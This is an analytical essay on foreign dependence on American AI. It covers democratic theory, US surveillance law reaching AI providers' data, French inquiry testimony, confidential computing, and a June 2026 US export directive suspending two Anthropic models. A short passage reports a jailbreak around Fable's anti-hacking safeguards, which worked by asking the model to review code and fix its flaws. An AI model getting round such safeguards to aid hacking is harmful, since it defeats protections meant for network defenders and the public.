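Other Europeans took the dispute mainly as a warning about dependence. *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (Ball, 2026) quotes Marc De Vos, of the Brussels think tank Itinera, as saying that governments outside the United States "have to control" their own technology. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London thought these governments might instead buy more American models for defence, for fear of falling behind. These critics are scholars and campaigners, and nearly all of them are European.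 According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, European governments said almost nothing, partly because they did not want to weaken the alliance with Washington further.

### Does being affected earn a say?

Foreigners could have a moral claim to a say even if they have no legal one. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gives the broadest version of this argument in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy can't choose its first voters by vote, because it would already need to know who may take part, so Goodin looks for a principle that doesn't depend on a vote. He argues that people make decisions together because their interests are intertwined, so everyone whose interests a decision may affect should have a say in it.

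He extends the principle to everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, because who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. If officials in Washington consider withdrawing a model from Kenya and then leave it alone, nothing happens to the translation bureau in Nairobi, but it had as much at stake as if they had withdrawn the model.

The obvious objection to this principle is that almost every decision could affect almost everyone. Goodin accepts this and concludes that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Many readers take this conclusion as proof that the principle is wrong. Robert Nozick had already given a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her choice deeply affects all four, but none of them has a right to vote on it. A developer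 that leaves an unprofitable market could likewise argue that the people affected have no right to vote on its decision.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey offer a more workable version, in which people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A hospital that uses an American model to check prescriptions has a much larger stake in an order to withdraw the model than a student who uses it for homework. The hospital's say could be three months' notice and a right to object, rather than a vote in American elections. This version still doesn't settle how large a stake must be to earn a say, or who should measure it.

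Another reply is that a state answers first to its own citizens, who pay its taxes and live under its laws. That justifies some priority, and an American government can reasonably supply American hospitals before Peruvian ones if computing power runs short, but it doesn't justify ignoring the Peruvians altogether. Goodin argued in an earlier essay, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), that duties to fellow citizens are a division of labour, in which each state looks after its own people because that usually works best for everyone. The arrangement fails when a person's own state can't provide what they need. Even a well-run Peruvian health ministry, for example, can't restore access to an American model.

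### The objection to a kind master

Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, outsiders can have a complaint even if nobody has mistreated them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. A slave with a kind master may go for years without a beating or an unwelcome order, but he still depends on the master's goodwill. To be free, he needs protection that doesn't depend on that goodwill, such as a law the master must obey.

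By this standard, a foreign government or company that has always treated its users well may still be dominating them. The EU obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in early June 2026 after weeks of negotiation, then lost it days later when the US government barred foreigners from using it. Washington lifted the restriction on 30 June. That largely repaired the harm for someone who cares only about how users are treated, but for Pettit the problem remains because the same officials could reimpose the restriction at any time.

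Pettit also argues that people who live at another's mercy learn to flatter and keep quiet. If the Heinrich Böll Foundation is right about why European governments said so little, those governments behaved as he would expect. But this is weak evidence for his argument, because they may have seen the matter as a contract dispute that was none of their business, or may not have wanted to draw attention to their own surveillance of foreigners.

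Critics reply that good treatment is what counts. A patient whose hospital catches a dangerous drug combination is better off, whatever the legal status of the model that caught it, and a hospital that switches to a weaker model to be more independent may harm her. This reply is strong when the alternative model is much worse. But a hospital must choose a model before it knows how the supplier will behave over the next ten years, so enforceable limits on the supplier have some value to it, as insurance does, even if it never needs them.

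Thomas Simpson raises a more basic objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argues that any large enough group of people could gang up on anyone, so nobody is ever free by Pettit's definition. The objection has less force here because millions of people would have trouble organising against one victim, whereas a single order to a single company was enough to cut off foreigners in June 2026.

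Domination also comes in degrees. The translation bureau can switch models within weeks, so its American supplier has limited power over it, while a hospital that has built its systems around one model is much more exposed. Both could become less exposed without getting a vote. A ban on sudden withdrawal would help if a court that the home government can't overrule enforced it, and so would a good alternative supplier. Pettit's argument therefore seems the more useful of the two for frontier AI, because it identifies particular protections and doesn't require deciding who belongs in a global electorate.

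### When people and their governments want opposite things

Goodin and Pettit are concerned with people, but governments represent them in diplomacy and don't always have their trust. In Pew's survey, far more Nigerians trusted the United States or China to regulate AI than trusted Nigeria to do so.

A journalist investigating corruption in her own interior ministry may have good reason to prefer a foreign model. American officials might be able to read her drafts on a server in Virginia, but they are unlikely to care about them, while her own police care a great deal. If her government requires AI companies to keep data inside the country, that reduces foreign surveillance but makes domestic surveillance easier. The Chinese journalist Shi Tao used an email provider within his government's reach. Yahoo's local business gave Chinese authorities information about his account, and in 2005 a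 court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

A foreign provider protects a journalist or dissident from her own government only if the provider's home government has no interest in helping that government. Irion cites reports that the Israeli military stored and analysed millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft later ended parts of its contract, but a Palestinian journalist would still have reason to avoid an American provider. Foreign companies may also refuse to serve the people who need them most. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left China and Iran off their lists of supported countries, so dissidents there can't openly use models that their governments would struggle to monitor.

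A small open-weight model on the journalist's own laptop would be less capable, but it would keep her drafts away from both governments as long as the laptop is secure. A say for her country, such as a vote in an international body, would help her less, because the government she is investigating would cast that vote. She would gain more from a right she could use herself, such as being able to appeal to a foreign court without her government's support.

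## What can US authorities learn from foreigners' use of American AI?

Two US laws mainly determine which American officials may read the drafts a foreign journalist keeps on a server in Virginia. Police and prosecutors use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which the CLOUD Act of 2018 extended to data that providers keep outside the United States. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them collect foreigners' communications without suspecting anyone of a crime. Section 702 is the bigger problem for a foreign government that wants to keep its plans private, though Europeans argue mostly about the CLOUD Act.

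### How the CLOUD Act works

In 2013, federal prosecutors in a drugs case demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the question before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act added a section to Title 18 of the U.S. Code that requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

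Control therefore replaced location as the deciding factor, as *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains. The Act doesn't define control. In civil lawsuits, some American judges ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents, and others ask whether it could obtain them in practice. An American company that owns and runs a data centre in Frankfurt would normally meet both tests.

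The law covers companies that carry messages and companies that store or process data for the public. A company that hosts an AI model fits the second description fairly well. American courts must also have jurisdiction over the provider, which they can have even over a European company if it does enough business in the United States.

Under the U.S. Code, investigators must meet different requirements for different kinds of data. They can use a subpoena, which needs no judge, to get a customer's name, address, log-in times, network address and card or bank account number. For other records about a customer, they need a court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For the contents of messages and files, they usually get a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the contents include evidence of a crime. While they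 prepare the paperwork, they can make the provider preserve for 90 days the data it already has, and they can renew this once for another 90 days.

The wording of the 1986 law still lets investigators obtain some stored contents with less than a warrant if they notify the customer, and they can often delay the notice. An appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and the Justice Department has since generally used warrants for contents. Foreigners abroad lack that constitutional protection, so they depend on the department's practice and on providers that insist on a warrant.

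Investigators with a warrant don't have to tell the customer, and a court can forbid the provider from telling them. The customer can't sue the provider for complying.

A provider has a limited statutory right to ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with foreign law. It must file within 14 days and reasonably believe that the customer is not a US citizen or resident, and that disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Only a government that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and offers providers similar rights can qualify. Even when these conditions are met, the judge may enforce the demand after weighing both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States and how badly investigators need the data.

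Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU opened talks in 2019 but still had no agreement in 2025. Without one, a provider facing an American warrant that conflicts with European law has to rely on comity, in which judges take other countries' interests into account. The CLOUD Act preserved comity, but in civil lawsuits, American judges who apply it usually order disclosure anyway.

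These agreements mainly help the partner country's police, who can send their orders straight to American companies. The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that Britain had made more than 20,000 requests under its agreement, while the United States had made 63. The agreements also benefit people abroad by allowing a provider to tell a partner country's government, even under a gag order, when US authorities demand the contents of an account belonging to one of that country's nationals or residents.

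European law restricts providers' compliance with US orders for data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, a provider that complies needs another justification under the GDPR, or it risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If it refuses, an American judge can hold it in contempt. Article 48 covers only personal data, but since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to guard against unlawful foreign government access to non-personal data they hold in the EU.

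### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise surveillance for up to a year at a time. A special court approves the kinds of intelligence they may seek and the rules for choosing targets, but doesn't approve individual targets. Analysts may target anyone they reasonably believe to be a foreigner outside the United States if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence.

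Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that bears on American security or foreign policy, which covers much of what any foreign ministry writes. In 2014, the Washington Post published details of a secret 2010 authorisation that listed 193 countries as valid subjects. The government counted about 292,000 targets in 2024. It also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on material collected under this law (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

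Telephone companies, email services and cloud companies must help when they receive a directive. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which would include many data centre operators. A company can challenge a directive in the special court, but the target never learns of it. The law contains no rule about where the data are stored. Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor whom Germany's data protection authorities consulted in 2021, advised that the law could apply to data that American companies hold in Europe.

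Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance continues because the court's yearly approvals remain valid after a lapse, so companies must still comply. The law was originally due to lapse in April. Republican defections defeated both a five-year and an 18-month renewal, and Congress instead passed short extensions, the last of them for 45 days, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court and stop cooperating during a lapse, though McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

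The current approvals last until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups were holding out for major reforms, including a long-sought warrant requirement for searching the collected material for Americans' messages. Foreigners would gain little from that requirement, so the debate matters to them mainly if Congress doesn't renew the law.

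Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence, also allows American agencies to collect data abroad without a company's help, by tapping cables and breaking into networks. A report by the French Sénat lists the order alongside FISA and the CLOUD Act as a way to compel cloud providers, but the order doesn't give agencies power over companies.

### What an AI provider has to hand over

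Authorities can obtain only what a provider has or can collect. A prompt must exist in readable form while the model answers it, and the provider may then delete or keep it. Consumer chatbots typically keep conversations until the user deletes them, while many business contracts limit storage to about 30 days or rule it out. A court order can override these terms. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case between the New York Times and OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted, and the obligation lasted until late September.

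Stored prompts, answers and uploaded files are almost certainly contents, so investigators would normally need a warrant for them. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's prompts, in a child abuse investigation. Fine-tuning data, the examples a customer supplies to adapt a model to its own work, are stored files like any others. The adapted model may repeat parts of this data, so a copy of the model could reveal some of it even after the customer deletes the originals.

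Agent logs are probably the most revealing. An agent that prepares a minister's weekly briefing might open her mailbox, her calendar and a dozen confidential reports. Its log can include text from all of them, as well as every search and command. The text counts as contents, while the time and network address of each step count as records, which authorities can get more easily. Investigators used to have to send separate demands to several companies to get this much information, but one AI provider may now have it all.

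The 1986 law's rule on contents held by data-processing companies also fits AI awkwardly, because it applies only when the company isn't authorised to access them for anything beyond storage and processing. A chatbot company that is allowed to train its next model on users' chats might not meet that condition. If a court agreed, those chats could have weaker legal protection than business customers' chats, unless the law's rules for messaging services covered them instead.

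### A ministry prepares for trade talks

Suppose a European economics ministry is preparing for tariff talks with Washington. It uses an American model hosted in a Frankfurt data centre that an American cloud company runs with European staff. Officials upload their red lines, ask the model how US negotiators might respond, and have an agent draft fallback positions.

| The ministry's data | Criminal investigators, using the CLOUD Act | Intelligence agencies, using Section 702 |
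|---|---|---|
| Names, log-in times, payment details | Yes, with a subpoena | Yes |
| Stored chats, uploaded files, agent logs, fine-tuning data | Yes, usually with a warrant | Yes |
| Prompts the provider never stores | No, the law covers only stored data | Yes, if the provider can copy them as they arrive |
| Stored files to which only the ministry has the key | Only in scrambled form | Only in scrambled form |

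An American prosecutor could hardly get a warrant for the ministry's negotiating red lines, because they aren't evidence of a crime. If she were investigating a company for bribing one of the ministry's officials, she could seek that official's chats, though the provider could object that the data belong to a foreign government. The CLOUD Act is therefore a limited threat to the ministry's negotiating position.

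But an intelligence agency would want those red lines. The ministry is a foreign power, its position bears on American foreign policy, and the agency doesn't need a judge's approval to target an official's account. Storing the data in Frankfurt doesn't prevent this if the American company can still retrieve it. European staff protect the data only if they can refuse an instruction from head office and do refuse it.

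A European provider with no American business would be outside both laws. The National Security Agency (NSA) could still try to break into its systems, but that takes more effort than sending a directive to an American company, and it may fail or cause a scandal. Using such a provider would make the ministry harder to spy on, which may be the most a government can hope for against a capable intelligence agency.

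The translation bureau in Nairobi, by contrast, has little that an intelligence agency would want, unless it translates for a government, an arms dealer or someone else who is already a target. Most foreigners who use American AI are in the bureau's position rather than the ministry's.

### What the companies said under oath

The best-known evidence on the subject comes from a French inquiry into public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, as witnesses for 10 June 2025. One of the senators' concerns was the Health Data Hub, a national medical research platform that ran on Microsoft's cloud.

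Senator Dany Wattebled asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data, entrusted to Microsoft by public bodies, would never go to the US government without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. heise's *Not sovereign* reported the refusal as a warning for the whole EU. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, the witnesses also said, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported Lagarde's testimony that European customers' data had not left the EU since January 2025, under a contractual guarantee. However, the CLOUD Act applies regardless of where the data are stored.

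Lawyers learned nothing new from Carniaux's refusal, since any American company with access to the data would have to give the same answer. The statement that no transfer had happened was more informative, and lawmakers on an inquiry by France's lower house tested it again on 13 May 2026 by questioning Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, testified that the company had never disclosed data from any European public administration. She reported one case involving a private company in the previous three years.

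Arnaud David of AWS said that no request, even a secret one, had led the company to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. He didn't mention individuals. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said American rules prevented his company from giving exact figures on FISA. Its transparency reports use ranges such as 0 to 500, and he said its French staff knew nothing more precise.

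Cyrielle Chatelain, who was leading the questioning, asked whether the companies would have to hand over French data if a judge upheld a demand and every appeal failed. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft challenges demands in court, and David said the situation had never arisen. Only Geraud de Lescazes answered directly, saying that Google complies with court orders, whether the judge is German, Chilean, American or French. Chatelain concluded that the others' answer was also yes.

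The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, told the companies that if their figures were right, the CLOUD Act and FISA would be useless, and wondered why Congress was debating FISA again. He had begun by saying that Microsoft dismissed an employee, Carniaux, days after Carniaux testified to the Senate. De Bilbao said the departure was unrelated to the testimony.

Latombe's doubt is fair for intelligence requests. A witness can only report what she knows, and a company that receives a secret directive has little reason to tell its French managers. The sworn denials are good evidence about ordinary criminal warrants, which companies can count and usually disclose, but much weaker evidence about Section 702.

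Since 2015, US law has let companies report FISA demands only in broad bands, and one demand can cover many accounts. For a single six-month period, Google has reported fewer than 500 demands for content that affected more than 100,000 accounts. None of these reports shows how often, if ever, an agency has used Section 702 to read someone's conversations with an AI model.

### The case that Europeans worry too much

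De Bilbao argued that the CLOUD Act doesn't allow automatic or mass access, since a judge must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a serious crime. The statute is a little looser, but requests for the contents of communications usually work this way. OpenAI also reported only 71 government requests for the second half of 2024, which led it to disclose data on 132 accounts. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users by then.

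Geraud de Lescazes testified that Google receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80 per cent of them. French police are far more likely than an American prosecutor to obtain a French citizen's Google data.

The EU has also given its own authorities a similar power through its e-Evidence regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from August 2026. The regulation lets authorities in one member country order a provider directly to hand over electronic evidence, wherever it is stored. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers American companies that offer services in the EU, so a prosecutor in Lyon can demand data stored in Oregon. This makes it hard for European governments to object in principle when another country uses the companies it regulates to get data stored abroad.

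Under the EU's rules, though, a provider can raise a conflict with any outside country's law, and a court must consider it. The CLOUD Act gives that right only for countries that have an agreement with the United States. The two systems also have very different effects because of where the companies are. A French order to an American company usually concerns someone in France, while American orders can reach people around the world whose only connection to the United States is the software they use.

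The argument about European hypocrisy also has limited relevance to Section 702, because e-Evidence covers only criminal cases. European intelligence agencies spy on foreigners, as the German and British court cases showed, and China has laws that compel companies to help its intelligence services. But no European agency has a domestic frontier developer that it could order to hand over users' prompts from around the world.

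Europeans are therefore right that American law lets US authorities obtain their data, though prosecutors rarely use it that way, as the companies say. A hospital or a small business has more reason to worry about criminals stealing its data than about the CLOUD Act. The lack of recorded cases is less reassuring for a foreign ministry, a central bank or a company bidding against an American defence contractor, because successful intelligence collection wouldn't appear in the records.

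### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

European organisations also need a legal basis for sending personal data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Since July 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework has let organisations in the EU send personal data to American companies that have signed up to it.

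What US authorities can learn depends on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022, which restricts electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for a list of purposes, whatever the target's nationality. The order also created a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from people in designated countries. The EU, Britain and Switzerland are designated, but Kenya and Brazil are not. People who complain receive a standard reply that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy. They aren't told which, or whether they were under surveillance.

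These limits would not protect the ministry's red lines, because the order lets agencies collect intelligence to understand a foreign government's intentions. It does forbid them from collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. If the agencies obey that ban, it gives some protection to a European manufacturer that uses an American model.

In 2023, three years before he questioned the cloud companies, Latombe challenged the framework in his own name. He argued that the review court was not independent of the US government and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court had sufficient guarantees of independence, and that European law does not require prior approval for bulk collection as long as a court can review it afterwards.

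The judges assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, before President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The removals left the board, which helps monitor the agencies' compliance, without enough members to act. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. That court rejected both of the framework's predecessors, so his defeat in the lower court is a poor guide to how the appeal will end.

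If he won, Europeans could still use American AI. After the 2020 ruling, most companies kept sending data to the US under standard contracts, but they had to assess whether American surveillance made those contracts worthless. A second such ruling would raise the same doubt. A US president could have much the same effect by revoking Biden's order.

### What encryption can protect

A ministry can encrypt its files with a key that only it holds. If the provider receives a demand for the files, it can hand over only encrypted data. The key must stay outside the provider's systems, because some cloud services let customers supply a key but store it where the provider's own software can use it.

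Encryption works for an archive but not for text that a model must process. A language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, so scrambled text would produce nonsense. When an official asks for a summary of an encrypted report, her software has to decrypt it first, and the provider's computers then hold the plain text at least until the model has answered. Some forms of encryption allow calculations on encrypted data, but they are much too slow for frontier models.

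Confidential computing protects the text while the model processes it. The chip encrypts part of its memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the data centre's staff and other software can't read the contents. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests a signed fingerprint of the program running in the protected memory from the chip. If the fingerprint matches a version the customer has approved, the customer's system releases the key to its files so the program can decrypt them inside that memory. Nvidia's recent AI chips support this, so it works for large models as well.

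De Bilbao testified that Microsoft can't supply data if the customer keeps the encryption keys, or if the data are in a certified French cloud run by an independent company. David similarly said that AWS's hardware prevents AWS staff from reaching customers' data. These are better safeguards than a promise to fight in court, because a company that loses in court still can't hand over data it is unable to read.

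They still require trust in somebody. A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the approved program copies each conversation to an ordinary log to check for misuse, the log is as exposed as any other file. To rule this out, the ministry would have to inspect the code, which an American developer may not allow for its best model. The ministry would also have to trust the chips' makers, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which are American companies too.

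The hardware also has flaws. In October 2025, American researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a remote hacker couldn't carry it out, but the company that runs the data centre could.

It is also unclear whether US authorities could make a provider redesign its service so that it can read the data again. A directive under Section 702 can require all assistance necessary for the surveillance, but no public ruling has established whether that includes writing new software. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, before the courts had settled the question.

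## Can Washington cut foreigners off from American AI?

In June 2026, Washington cut off an American AI company's foreign customers in one evening, with a single letter. Forcing a company to rewrite its software so that officials can read customers' data would probably mean a long court fight. Washington had tried to limit foreign access to AI once before, through a published rule with exceptions for friendly countries.

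### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips without a quota. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country, including Poland and Kenya, got a quota. Officials would normally approve licences up to the quota and refuse them beyond it, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. American cloud companies could get a general permit to build data centres abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and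 could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group.

The rule also restricted AI models, which no earlier export control had done. Companies would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more calculations, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusal, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. The exceptions were wide. A company based in the United States or an allied country could put such weights on servers anywhere outside the embargoed countries without a licence. The rule also exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, so fewer closed models would need a licence as open ones improved. But it covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so an Indian developer,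 for instance, could have needed Washington's permission to export its own model.

None of this limited hosted access. The translation bureau in Nairobi could have kept sending contracts to any American model, because doing so would not have moved the weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that allies in the middle tier objected strongly. Ten of the eighteen favoured countries were EU members, but the other seventeen members, including Poland and Portugal, faced quotas. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not replace the rule. Thirteen months later,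 it treated all foreign countries alike, including the eighteen allies the rule had favoured.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lobbying had reportedly shortened the period from 90 days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to selected organisations that defend networks and infrastructure.

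Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, a non-public notice telling one company that an export now needs a licence. Anthropic would need one before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad or on its own staff in California. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards.

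The seriousness of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, summarises press reports that Amazon had flagged the technique and that senior officials thought it dangerous enough to want the model taken down. According to those reports, some of the officials involved later considered the document that had alarmed them misleading. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive, a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never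 raised the matter.

The letter applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It had hundreds of millions of users and no quick way to establish their nationality. A network address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship, so it can't distinguish a French nurse in Boston from her American colleague. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people also reach a model through another company's software. The developer may then know only which company is paying. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

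Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. But the models were three days old, so few customers can have come to depend on them. The Nairobi bureau could go back to the model it had used the week before. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, judged the short-term harm to Europe small, except for some cyberdefence, because GPT-5.5 remained available and was comparable to Fable for most work. The episode shows how quickly Washington can act, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital lost a model it had relied on for two years.

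On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it again. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House. Fable remained switched off. Over the next few days, selected American organisations could use Mythos to search their networks for flaws, while their counterparts abroad could not. Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

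Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. The company had also added a safeguard that blocked the disputed technique. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic still had to work out with the government which foreign organisations could use Mythos.

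### How a prompt became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An export doesn't have to cross a border. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company that shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian engineer in Texas has exported them to Iran. The rule turns on who receives the technology, which is how a letter about exports could bar people sitting in Anthropic's own offices. (Permanent residents normally count as Americans for this purpose. Because the letter isn't public, it is unclear whether they did here.)

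The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for the second concern. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The concern about military intelligence also doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for users such as a hospital in Denmark.

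Commerce has routinely used is-informed letters to stop American firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security notes, and a public rule often follows. This letter was new because it treated the use of a running model as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

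When a hosted model translates a lease for the Nairobi bureau, only the translation leaves the data centre. Hoefer asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of computing an answer, or the capability. If the export is the answer, Commerce would have a plausible case for controlling working attack code and almost none for controlling a translated lease. If it is the capability, one dangerous skill is enough to make every use of the model an export.

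Commerce did not put the June letter through an interagency review and didn't need to, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but not necessarily the letters that make a licence necessary. Kessler said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and that its AI testing centre carries out such assessments. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

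The lack of review could be a weakness in court, because the statute provides for an interagency process to identify emerging technologies. It also matters to allies, who would normally expect someone at the State Department to ask how a measure will affect them.

No court has decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have it set aside, but the withdrawal probably left the judges little to decide. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. A developer that doubts the government's authority must still obey at once or risk severe penalties while it argues. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed within hours. Kessler told the committee that BIS could restrict the models of developers that stay out of the voluntary scheme, and that the industry now knew this.

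How often Washington cuts foreigners off again depends partly on a choice it hasn't made openly. Hoefer describes two approaches: the government could control a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, or control any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are widely available. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach. The second is easier to administer and reduces the risk of acting too late, since a government can't recall a capability once it has spread. The first isn't clearly better for users abroad, because it would lead to fewer cut-offs but would apply them to the models for which those users have no substitute.

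### What allies asked for

The EU probably lost an offer of the stronger model, Mythos, rather than a tool it was already using. Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA would have been the first EU body to have it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the agency ever had access. Chatham House writes that the EU lost access days later, and Shamir writes that it had obtained access. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official said in early June that the agency had no active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes the two sides as still discussing how to make access secure.

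The Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that such models raise serious security concerns but said that measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). National politicians were angrier. In France, criticism came from across the political spectrum. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called AI a matter of national sovereignty, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla, by contrast, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. Christakis and Shamir reply that European banks and hospitals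 need such models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

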